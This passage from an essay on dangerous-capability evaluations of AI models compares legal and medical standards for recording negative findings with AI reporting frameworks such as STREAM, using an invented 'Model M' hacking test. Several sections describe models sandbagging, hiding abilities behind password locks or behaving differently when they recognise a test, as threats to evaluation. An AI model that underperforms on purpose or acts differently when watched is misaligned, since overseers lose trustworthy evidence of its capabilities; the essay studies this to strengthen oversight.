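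Underwriters need not investigate figures that an outside expert has certified unless they have reason to doubt them. In *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004), banks that had sold WorldCom's bonds relied on the telephone company's audited accounts, which turned out to be fraudulent. WorldCom had reported spending a much smaller share of its revenue on using other companies' networks than its closest competitors did. The judge ruled that a jury could treat this as a red flag that the banks should have investigated, despite the auditor's approval. JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks, settled for $2 billion shortly before trial.

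To help establish this defence, underwriters commonly ask lawyers for a negative-assurance letter. The lawyers describe the documents they reviewed and the meetings they attended, and state that nothing came to their attention that made them believe the registration statement was misleading. They usually exclude the financial figures and add that they have not independently verified the facts. Anthropic's "no indication" sentence about Claude Opus 5.5's hacking ability is a similar claim, but in their letter the lawyers also describe the work behind the claim and what it doesn't cover.

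### What transfers to capability testing

A reviewer should judge the method separately from the result, as courts do in records cases. Sixty failures don't show whether Model M's testers searched well. A developer that reports using "tools such as a web browser" repeats the CIA's mistake, because a reader can't tell whether the testers also tried the hacking script that anyone can download. The developer should list every tool, prompt strategy and budget, or explain why it left out the obvious ones.

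Model M's developer could also disclose gaps as land assessors do. Its testers built only one network, which included no employees for the model to deceive. The developer should state both limits, describe what it did to make up for them and judge how much they weaken the declaration. A gap that could plausibly reverse the conclusion is a reason not to sign.

Warning signs in capability testing often look like the one at WorldCom, a figure that is out of line with comparable ones. If Model M fails a test that models of similar general ability pass, or a volunteer reports that the model almost succeeded, someone should find out why it failed before treating the result as good news. The developer may have an innocent explanation, as in Weisberg's case, but should investigate that explanation before relying on it.

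Developers can easily copy the legal practice of sampling the negatives. Suppose a program marks 20,000 attempts as failures, and experts read a random 300 of them and agree with every mark. The developer can be 95% confident that the program mislabelled less than 1% of the 20,000, but that still allows nearly 200 hidden successes. This might be acceptable in a lawsuit, but it is not enough to support a declaration that a model "cannot" do something, since a single success would disprove it. The experts should therefore also read the most suspicious attempts, such as those in which the model got furthest.

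The land regulation also offers a precedent for making declarations expire, in its case after 180 days. That would be too long for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, whose test results changed within a month. A new version of the model or a large improvement in scaffolding should therefore end the declaration early.

### What does not transfer

Documents and soil don't change when someone searches them, so a random sample gives a fair picture of the rest. People do hide or destroy documents, but courts can question those people under oath and compare their accounts with other records. A sandbagging model, however, may hold back in every attempt. Experts could then read all 60 of Model M's transcripts, find that the testers had marked each one correctly, and still be wrong about what the model can do.

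Lawyers and land assessors also know more than AI testers about where to look. An agency can list its record systems, and assessors know from decades of experience that petrol stations leak. AI testers have no comparable list of ways to draw out a model's abilities.

Another difference is that a reasonable search can settle a legal case but can't establish that a model is safe. Weisberg's case ended even though the plate never turned up, because the court only had to decide whether the FBI had done its duty. A careful developer may likewise deserve no blame for missing a dangerous ability, but the public would face the same danger as if the developer had been careless. Showing that the search was reasonable can justify a signature, but the developer still needs a margin of safety or safeguards in case the search missed something.

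The legal standards have force because someone can challenge the signer and a court can act on the challenge. Weisberg spent more than a decade suing the FBI and got a better search and a better account of it. Investors had billions of dollars at stake in WorldCom. Courts can order a new search or a new trial, or make the signer pay, so people have a reason to look carefully before they sign. A developer who signs a declaration about a dangerous capability faces these consequences only where a statute or contract gives someone the right to enforce the declaration.

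## How medicine records a negative finding

Courts mainly ask whether a search was reasonable. Doctors also need to know whether the finding was right, because a missed cancer can kill the patient however careful the examination was. So medicine has developed ways to check the search itself. Four have close parallels in capability testing: the procedure for declaring death while a ventilator keeps the heart beating, the performance measures for colonoscopy, a requirement in drug trials called assay sensitivity, and CONSORT, a checklist for reporting trials.

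### Declaring death on a ventilator

After a devastating brain injury, a ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating even though the brain has stopped working. Doctors can then declare death by neurological criteria, commonly called brain death. In the UK, this means the patient has permanently lost the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe, because the brainstem no longer functions. UK doctors declare death this way for about 1,500 patients a year, according to *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death* (2025), from the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The American counterpart to this code is the American Academy of Neurology's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria Consensus Practice Guideline* (2023), whose recommendations Guideline Central (2023) summarises.

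Before testing for brain death, doctors need a reason to expect that brain function is absent. They must know what injured the brain, and brain scans must fit that explanation. If a patient is in a coma, isn't breathing and has no reflexes, but nobody knows why, American doctors should look for the cause instead of starting the tests. Doctors must also allow time for recovery. British doctors wait at least six hours after the last reflex or breath, or 24 hours if the brain lacked oxygen.

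Next, they rule out conditions that look like brain death. Cold, sedatives, paralysing drugs and severely abnormal blood chemistry can all suppress a patient's responses. *Brain death*, a clinical review, adds nerve disorders and botulism. In both countries the patient's temperature must be at least 36°C. If American doctors can't measure the level of a sedative, they wait at least five half-lives, by which time about 3% of the drug remains. Doctors who suspect a paralysing drug can stimulate a nerve and watch for a twitch. If the muscle twitches, paralysis alone doesn't explain the patient's stillness.

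Some of the limits are conventions. *Metabolic Derangements That May Confound BD/DNC Evaluation* (2023), a supplement to the American guideline, lists blood values that could distort the examination, but states that the exact values are uncertain and based only on consensus. It lists sodium below 130 millimoles per litre, whereas British doctors may go ahead with the examination at 125.

In the examination, doctors try to provoke a response by shining a light into the eyes, touching the corneas, running ice-cold water into the ears, pressing hard above the eyes, and stimulating the throat and windpipe. If the brainstem responds to any of these, the patient is not dead and the process stops.

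The last step is the apnoea test. Doctors disconnect the ventilator, supply oxygen and let carbon dioxide build up in the blood, which would normally make a person breathe. A single breath rules out the diagnosis. But the absence of breathing counts only if the carbon dioxide has reached 60 millimetres of mercury and risen by at least 20, and the blood's pH has fallen below 7.3. British doctors use nearly the same limits. If the carbon dioxide doesn't reach them, the doctors have to continue, repeat the test or find other evidence.

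Capability testing has no agreed equivalent of the apnoea test's carbon dioxide target, which ensures that the stimulus is strong enough to provoke a response. A report that a model failed 60 times may not show whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit the capability.

When doctors can't complete part of the examination, because of an eye injury for example, they can add a test such as a scan of blood flow to the brain, but they must still do every other part they can. American doctors also may not use a scan to overrule a sign of brain activity. By the same rule, if Model M stole the records once, its developer could not use a poor score on a general hacking quiz to overrule that result.

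The two countries agree on most of this, but differ on several points that affect what the signature means:

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| What must have stopped | The brainstem | The whole brain, including the brainstem |
| Who examines an adult | Two doctors with more than five years' full registration, at least one of them a consultant | One trained, credentialed clinician, with a second optional |
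| How often | Two full sets of tests, each with an apnoea test | At least one examination and one apnoea test |
| Children | Same as adults from age two; below that, 24 hours between the two sets | Two examinations by different clinicians, at least 12 hours apart, each with an apnoea test |
| If surgeons have removed part of the skull to relieve pressure | An additional test is recommended | Not a sufficient reason for an additional test |
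| CT angiography, a scan of blood vessels, as an additional test | A UK guideline supports it for adults | Not recommended |

A second examiner protects well against slips and poor technique, but less well against a mistake that both examiners share, such as not knowing that the patient had taken a sedative. Excluding mimics therefore matters even where two doctors sign. Both countries also bar anyone involved in transplanting the patient's organs from making the declaration.

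British doctors follow and record the steps on a standard form, the Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine's *Form for the Diagnosis of Death using Neurological Criteria* (2025). They must use the latest version, even when a hospital has copied the form into its electronic records. The Academy also wants a system for reviewing difficult cases, and it revised the 2025 code partly in response to what it calls very rare misdiagnoses. In the US, the guideline comes with a checklist, but hospitals write their own policies. *Variability in Diagnosing Brain Death at an Academic Medical Center* cites studies that found wide variation in what those policies require doctors to document.

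*Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* argues, more fundamentally, that the American guideline conflicts with the model law on which US states base their definition of death. The law refers to the irreversible end of "all functions of the entire brain", but doctors who follow the guideline may declare death even if the part of the brain that regulates hormones still works. The British definition avoids the problem because it concerns the brainstem, and the Academy states openly that other functions may continue.

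For AI testers, the most useful part of the procedure is ruling out mimics. A refusal, sandbagging, a crashed tool, a blocked connection or a token limit that cuts an attempt short can look like inability. Testers could rule out some of these easily, for example by having Model M open a harmless file before each attempt, using the same tools and connection it needs for the theft. Success would show that the model could have acted, just as a muscle twitch shows that a patient could have moved.

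### Measuring the person who searches

In a screening colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for cancers and adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. If the doctor finds nothing, the patient may not need another examination for ten years.

Doctors performed colonoscopies for more than two decades before they realised how much the results depended on the doctor. In a 1997 study that gave patients two colonoscopies in succession, the first missed 24% of adenomas, and individual doctors' miss rates ranged from 17% to 48%. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* explains why doctors had not noticed. They are aware only of the growths they find, so a doctor who misses half of all growths can sincerely believe they are very good at the job. An AI tester who draws out only half of a model's abilities would have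 the same impression of their own work.

Medical bodies responded by measuring the search. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* reviewed guidelines from 14 organisations and found three measures used most often:

- how often the doctor reaches the caecum, the far end of the bowel (11 organisations), which doctors can prove with photographs
- the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (10)
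- the withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends looking on the way out (7)

The best-known evidence on withdrawal time comes from Barclay and colleagues (2006), who followed 12 experienced gastroenterologists in one American practice. In 2,053 first-time screening examinations, doctors whose withdrawals averaged at least six minutes found abnormal growths in 28.3% of patients, against 11.8% for faster doctors, and advanced growths in 6.4%, against 2.6%. The study did not assign doctors to work quickly or slowly, so the slower ones may have found more because they were more careful in other ways. It also did not measure how many patients later developed cancer.

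Corley and colleagues (2014) linked doctors' adenoma detection rates to missed cancers. They examined 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists in a large American health system and found 712 cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years later. The doctors' detection rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Patients whose doctors were in the highest fifth had about half the risk of a later cancer compared with patients whose doctors were in the lowest fifth. Each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk. If that relationship held steadily, a doctor who found adenomas in 35% of patients would have about 26% fewer later cancers among their patients than one who found them in 25% (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

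This study was also observational, but other studies had similar results. *Higher Adenoma Detection Rates at Screening Associated With Lower Long-Term Colorectal Cancer* (Cross, Robbins and colleagues, 2022) followed 40,085 people for a median of 17 years in a British trial of a shorter bowel examination. It again found fewer cancers and cancer deaths where detection had been higher. *Quality Assurance of Screening Colonoscopy in Austria and Europe* reports that in Austria, being examined by a doctor with a low detection rate was as large a risk factor for later cancer as having had high-risk growths.

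The targets have risen as evidence has accumulated. *Artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* reports that European guidance from 2017 sets a minimum detection rate of 25%. In 2024, the two main American societies raised their target to 35% and the minimum average withdrawal time from six minutes to eight. A study of 31,780 colonoscopies, *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, supports the longer time. It found no sudden improvement at six minutes, and the benefit of each extra minute peaked at about eight.

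Withdrawal time is still only a rough guide to skill. *Negative effect of prolonged cecal intubation time on adenoma detection* notes that longer withdrawal does not guarantee better detection, since a doctor can take a long time and still examine the colon poorly. *Challenges Facing the Detection of Colonic Polyps* reports that doctors find more when they know someone is monitoring them. The detection rate counts patients with at least one adenoma found, so finding a second in the same patient does not raise a doctor's rate.

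AI developers mostly report the equivalent of withdrawal time, such as the number of attempts, tokens or hours. The equivalent of the detection rate would be the share of known abilities that a team of testers finds. To measure this, a developer could give its testers several models, some with a planted ability, without revealing which ones. The auditing game by Taylor and colleagues was similar, and its testers did poorly.

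### Proving that the test could have found something

Suppose a drug company compares a new painkiller with an established one and finds no difference. This could mean that both drugs worked, or that neither had any effect in this trial, perhaps because the patients were about to recover anyway.

*Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), known as E10, is a common guideline for drug regulators from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a trial finds a difference, that result proves the trial had assay sensitivity. If it finds none, the company needs other evidence that the trial could have detected one.

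E10 calls for evidence that similar past trials regularly separated effective drugs from ineffective ones, and that the company ran the new trial well. Past trials don't always provide this assurance. In depression, for example, effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run studies. A poorly run trial can also hide a real difference, as when patients don't take their pills, take other medicines as well, or have been misdiagnosed.

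The more direct solution is a trial in which one group receives the new drug, another a placebo, and a third a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial was able to detect an effect, so the new drug probably lacks one. If neither beats the placebo, the trial has failed and the company has learned little about its drug.

The known drug serves as a positive control, the role that Kaur wants a reference model to play in AI testing. Model M's testers would run the control on the same imitation network, with the same tools, prompts and token budget:

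| Control model | Model M | What the testers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The test can detect the ability, so Model M's failures count as evidence |
| Fails | Fails | The test may be broken or too hard, so Model M's failures mean little |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Model M has the ability |
| Fails | Succeeds | Model M has the ability, and the testers should find out why the control failed |

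The choice of control matters because a study that could detect only large effects would be poor evidence that a drug has no small ones. For studies of whether a drug disturbs the heart's rhythm, another ICH guideline, E14 (2005), recommends a control drug that lengthens one interval of the heartbeat by about 5 milliseconds, which is close to the smallest effect that worries regulators.

Claude Mythos Preview, the control suggested earlier for Model M, would be dramatic in this sense. A test that detects a model that strong might still miss one barely able to rob a small firm. Model M's testers would do better to add, as a second control, the weakest model known to have managed a comparable theft.

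The testers also need a control that hides an ability, such as a password-locked model, to learn whether they would catch a model that underperforms on purpose. If they can't elicit the control's hidden ability, they have little reason to assume that they would have elicited any hidden ability in Model M.

### Reporting the trial

Even a well-designed trial is hard to judge from a vague report. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a minimum list of what authors should report about a randomised trial. Medical researchers published it in 1996 and revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items, including where readers can find the trial's registration and analysis plan, how the researchers chose the number of participants, and what harms occurred.

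Trial reports also include a diagram of how many people entered the trial, received each treatment, dropped out and reached the final analysis. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* opens with the principle behind these practices, that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". A diagram of Model M's test might show that the testers began 75 attempts, discarded 15 because of technical faults and analysed 60. A reader would then want to know what happened in the 15 discarded attempts.

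The checklist seems to have helped, though less than its supporters might have hoped. Turner and colleagues (2012) pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials in a review for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence. Reporting looked better in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in those that didn't on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

The largest improvement was in the share of trials that adequately described how they kept the next patient's treatment group secret from the staff enrolling patients. Staff who know the next assignment can steer healthier patients towards one treatment. In journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist, 45% of trials described this adequately, against 22% in other journals, so more than half fell short on a basic point even where the journal supported the checklist. The comparison can't prove that CONSORT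 caused the improvement, because better journals may have been more likely to endorse it, and few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences.

AI evaluators who write their own checklists should expect a similar result unless someone checks the completed reports and sends back incomplete ones. Even a complete report can describe a bad test, since an evaluator could fill in every item about Model M's attempts after testing it on a network where no model could succeed.

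### Base rates and missed cases

Measures of colonoscopy quality work because doctors know roughly how common adenomas are. If one doctor finds them in 7% of patients and colleagues who see similar patients find them in 35%, the first doctor is almost certainly missing many. Nobody has a comparable figure for dangerous capabilities. Developers release a small number of leading models, each different from the last, so if a team finds no dangerous ability in three of them, the team might have tested carelessly or the models might not have any.

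Doctors also find out about many of their mistakes. Corley and colleagues could count 712 later cancers because the health system kept records on its patients for years. A false declaration about an AI model may never be discovered, since a criminal who gets useful help from the model has good reason to keep quiet.

Brain death is the exception within medicine and is closer to AI testing, in that most mistakes would go undetected because doctors normally withdraw the ventilator after the declaration. The small number of known misdiagnoses is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, and the procedure has to rely on strict preconditions and repeated tests instead of a measured error rate.

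AI testers have an advantage over doctors, who can't preserve a patient unchanged and repeat the examination with next year's instruments. A developer can keep the exact version of a model that it declared safe and test it again a year later with better scaffolding and more computation. The retest needs the original version because a newer checkpoint may succeed, as Mythos Preview's did on Cooling Tower, even if the earlier testers missed nothing. If developers retested the original versions and published how many of their declarations proved wrong, they would start building the record of missed cases that doctors already have for colonoscopy.

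## What the evaluation report must contain

Retesting an old model means little without a record of how the first test worked. Outsiders need the same information to judge, on the day of release, a declaration that a dangerous capability is absent. Medicine has the CONSORT checklist for this. The closest equivalent for dangerous-capability evaluations is STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

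STREAM applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Its first version covers only chemical and biological weapons, but McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to hacking would be fairly easy. Benchmarks are only part of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that they made up about 80% of the biological-risk evaluations in Google DeepMind's model reports, 50% of those in OpenAI's and 40% of those in Anthropic's. STREAM offers only preliminary guidance for trials with volunteers, such as the one with 153 novices.

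### The 28 criteria and how to score them

| Group | Criteria | What the report must state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model behind each test, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | A test can be hard and still have little to do with the feared harm |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, and who or what graded the answers | A faulty key or an overly strict grader makes a capable model look weak |
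| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and limits | A refusal or a poor setup can look like inability |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | An average can hide a few dangerous answers |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it | A score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know what a novice or an expert would get |
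| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time allowed, and any disagreement | Two teams can draw different conclusions from the same scores |

At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any single test, because the criteria for human graders and automated graders are alternatives, as are those for tests with and without a human baseline.

A reviewer gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. To earn half a point, the report must contain everything on a short list of essentials for that criterion. A full point also requires all or most of a longer list. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a company that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short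 of full marks on any criterion.

STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not the safety of the model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on a badly flawed test can still earn every point, though its readers could then see the flaws.

### What a declaration of absence needs most

A rule-out score is one that the developer will treat as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. In an imaginary example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer decides that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would show that a model lacks expert skill at fixing laboratory procedures. Science undergraduates score 60% on the test, and answering its questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that scores lower than the students is unlikely to offer expert help. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and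 the developer would have to test further.

The report must also state whether the developer chose the threshold before or after the test. Suppose Model M's testers had planned to treat reaching the second server as a warning sign, and Model M reached it four times. They could easily persuade themselves afterwards that only a complete theft mattered. If they had preregistered the plan, by publishing it or filing it with a credible outside body, they would have to explain the change. Preregistration shows that a developer didn't change the threshold after seeing the results, though the threshold may have been too lenient from the start.

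Because a rule-out score concerns only one test, the developer should also state what results would have "falsified" its overall conclusion. The example in STREAM lists five conditions, such as beating human experts on at least two benchmarks or raising novices' success by 30 percentage points, and puts the model in a higher risk level if it meets any three. If a developer can't name a result that would have changed its conclusion, readers have little reason to think its tests influenced the decision.

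Rule-out scores can mislead readers who don't know which safeguards were active. If a model refuses 20 questions on a 50-question test and gets 80% of the rest right, it scores 48% when testers mark refusals as wrong. That puts it below a rule-out score of 60%, although its real ability is far above that level. STREAM therefore requires developers to report which safeguards were on, whether testers tried to get round them, and how much refusals affected the result. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards, because removing them can also impair a model's performance. In one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards scored higher on two tests than the version without them.

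A report that only lists its elicitation methods earns half a point. For full marks, it must give details such as limits on time or tokens, the data used for fine-tuning and, if possible, sample prompts. These details matter because "we fine-tuned the model" could mean weeks of work with excellent examples or an afternoon with bad ones.

Uncertainty matters most when a result is close to the rule-out score. STREAM's sample text describes a model that averages 47.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, but scores 68.8% in its best run. With a rule-out score of 60%, this model would be cleared based on its average but not its best run. The developer should decide in advance which figure to compare with the rule-out score.

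The report must also state how long the responsible team had to consider the results before release, which for some past releases was only hours or days. It must state whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. To earn full marks, it must also summarize any disagreement and how the company handled it, or state that there was none and explain how the company would have handled one. Outsiders can't easily check this, so a company that falsely reported unanimity would still get the points.

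None of the 28 criteria asks directly about sandbagging, evaluation awareness or positive controls, so anyone declaring an ability absent should add these items.

### A specimen record for Model M

Model M's test concerns hacking, so STREAM doesn't strictly apply, but most of its criteria are still relevant. This record describes the test behind the executive's declaration, with invented details.

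| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Declaration | Model M cannot carry out a complete intrusion into a small company's network without expert help |
| Threat model | A person with no hacking experience and less than $1,000 who wants to steal customer records |
| Rule-out result | No theft in at least 59 attempts, which would put the success rate below 5% with 95% confidence if the attempts are independent. We filed this with a government institute on 2 March, before testing began |
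| Version and safeguards | A copy of the release version that we retrained not to refuse, with all filters off. It refused nothing |
| Elicitation | A command line, a web browser and three styles of prompt, with up to 20 million tokens per attempt. We did not fine-tune on worked examples or supply ready-made hacking scripts |
| Attempts | We began 75. A server fault stopped 15, and we kept their logs. The other 60 were ten from each of six starting points on one imitation network |
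| Result | No thefts in 60 attempts. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is 4.9% if the attempts are independent, and about 16% if attempts from the same starting point are strongly alike (a correlation of 0.5). The best attempt reached two of the five servers |
| Comparison | Three of four apprentice security testers stole the records within two days. An older model known to manage such thefts succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts |
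| Signs of holding back | We read all 60 transcripts and found no remarks about being tested. We did not try our methods on a model trained to hide the ability |
| What would have changed our conclusion | One theft, or three attempts that reached the server holding the records. We filed this on 2 March too |
| Forecast | Better scaffolding could let Model M finish the theft within six months. We will retest by 1 September, or sooner if we change the model |
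| Time to interpret | Nine working days between the last attempt and the decision |
| Disagreement | One of five evaluators objected that six starting points on one network can't support the word "cannot". The executive read the objection before signing |
| Withheld | The network's layout and the full prompts. The institute has read them, and its statement is attached |

The report documents weak evidence well. The developer met its rule-out condition only if the 60 attempts were independent, and the record gives good reason to doubt that they were. It also shows that the testers skipped fine-tuning and left out scripts that any attacker could download. A reader would probably side with the evaluator who objected. The results support the narrower statement that Model M never stole the records from this network in 60 attempts with these tools. If the developer had published only the declaration,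 outsiders could not have known how much narrower the evidence was than the claim.

### What three reports from 2025 left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), published soon after STREAM, uses that standard to assess three model reports from that spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three analysts chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts separately assessed most of the tests (one made the first assessment of Gemini), and then all three settled differences together. They also invited the companies to challenge the results. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently.

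Of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight for at least one test. Another eight received half marks at best, and no report even partly met the remaining seven. Results for individual tests were much worse than these combined totals. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological threats. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

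Of the seven unmet criteria, Reed and colleagues single out three:

- a sample question from the test
- full details of elicitation
- concrete conditions that would have falsified the conclusion

Anthropic's report on Opus 4, for example, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required factual recall or planning. Even a sample question with the pathogen's name blacked out would have helped.

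OpenAI and Anthropic already had some of the material needed to say which results would falsify their risk conclusions. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk level. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a formula. They ask only that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk, which the developers could later revise.

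The o3 report also shows how much the question format can change a reader's impression. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used an early version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models in that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

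A reader of OpenAI's report might reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than its predecessor, but the harder format showed a gain of nine percentage points. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, which can be well below 100% if some questions or answers contain errors. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this wasn't an attempt to mislead. But a claim that a new model "adds little" could easily be based on a tie like this one.

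The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they took a harder format of the test than Gemini did. Even so, readers could not have known from the original chart alone that the model was performing at roughly expert level.

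### Reporting in 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and a later comparison gives this some support. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) lists rule-in and rule-out thresholds, baselines and elicitation setups among the details that developers disclosed. But the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. A developer whose framework lacks one has to improvise a number when it sets a rule-out score.

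The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was unusually open. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI published its own evaluation. But *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points out that key sections of the risk report remained redacted and much of the capability testing relied on internal methods, so outsiders still could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

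Reporting on AI benchmarks is also poor in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5% left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the token limit. When a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none. Because most of these benchmarks are ordinary ones, the figures suggest that leaving out the setup is common across the field and has little to do with protecting dangerous information. They don't show how well developers report dangerous-capability tests.

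Reuel and colleagues responded with software that gathers existing records into a standard card and flags whatever is missing. Evaluators often ignore new forms, so the software doesn't require them to fill one in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken the more traditional approach of drafting best practices for automated benchmarks, and invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026.

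### What developers cannot publish

A full account of a weapons-related evaluation could help someone build the weapon. STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's attestation in the model report. Reed and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for elicitation methods that might help attackers or have commercial value. The outside party would check that the methods followed best practice and say so publicly.

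Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies, which are AI developers. It sorts information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, a sample question, participants' expertise, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and elicitation techniques in outline |
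| 3 | The developer and others who need it to manage the risk | Specific ways to exploit the model, training data and private test sets |

STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum's tiers both call for a public sample question, which Reed and colleagues couldn't find in any of the three reports. They differ on two items that are central to a declaration of absence. STREAM recommends publishing the reasoning that connects the results to the conclusion, and publishing elicitation details unless they are sensitive. The Forum places detailed interpretation and elicitation in the second tier. It acknowledges that many experts wanted elicitation to be public, and suggests that developers might at least publish general principles or the number of hours they spent. But as in colonoscopy, hours alone indicate little about the quality of a search.

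The tier can also depend on the result. If a test uncovers a way to misuse the model, the details should stay private. Some of the experts the Forum consulted argue that a claim that a model can't do something calls for more openness than usual. If Model M really can't steal from a network, a list of failed prompts should be of little use to an attacker, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. This argument is sound for most of the record, but a detailed attack plan is dangerous even if the tested model failed to carry it out. Publishing a whole set of test questions can also spoil it for future use, because later models may be trained on the answers.

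The main objection to secrecy is that it can hide weak evidence as easily as dangerous information. Outsiders can't distinguish a developer that withholds an excellent elicitation method from one that never had a good method. A reviewer's attestation helps only if it is specific. "We have reviewed the withheld material" could mean that the reviewer found the material convincing, or merely that the reviewer received it. A useful attestation would state what the reviewer saw, what they concluded from it, and any reservations they had.

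The reviewer also needs a way to make public statements without going through the developer. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

STREAM says little about the circumstances in which evaluators worked. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal by Staufer and colleagues, covers more of this context, including the computing and data available to evaluators and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Such a card should record, for example, that METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. A reader who knows about the time limit will give less weight to the absence of a worrying result.

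### Limiting the claim to what others can check

Vishwarupe and colleagues want to penalise secrecy by having NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require an inventory of safety claims with any paper that makes them. Authors would list each claim, the evidence someone would need to evaluate it, and its scope. The scope would include which version they tested and whether the model might have recognised the test. The proposal builds on the first version of STREAM.

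It also has three tiers, but they determine how much the authors may claim. If the evidence is public, the authors may draw ordinary conclusions from it. If only a confidential panel can see it, they may draw strong but qualified ones. If even the panel can't see it, they may mention the result as background but not use it to show that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim. Under the Forum's tiers, by contrast, a company could keep its evidence private and still declare the ability absent.

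An invented example shows what a panel might publish. The authors of an imaginary paper claim that a model falls below a threshold for help with weapons, based on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope but lists three reservations:

- the automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts
- the testers used no agent scaffolding
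- nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test

A reader can learn a good deal from this without seeing any prompts. The second reservation alone would rule out applying the result to a model that uses tools.

Critics could object that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and has ties to the companies it would judge. The proposal would exclude anyone who had co-written a paper with the authors in the past five years, and would limit the first trial to five papers per conference, at 40 to 60 hours of work each. Critics could also object that companies would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit to NeurIPS because peer review gives their work a legitimacy that a company website can't. That may be true of research papers, but companies make most of their declarations of absence in model reports, which they publish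 themselves on the day of release.

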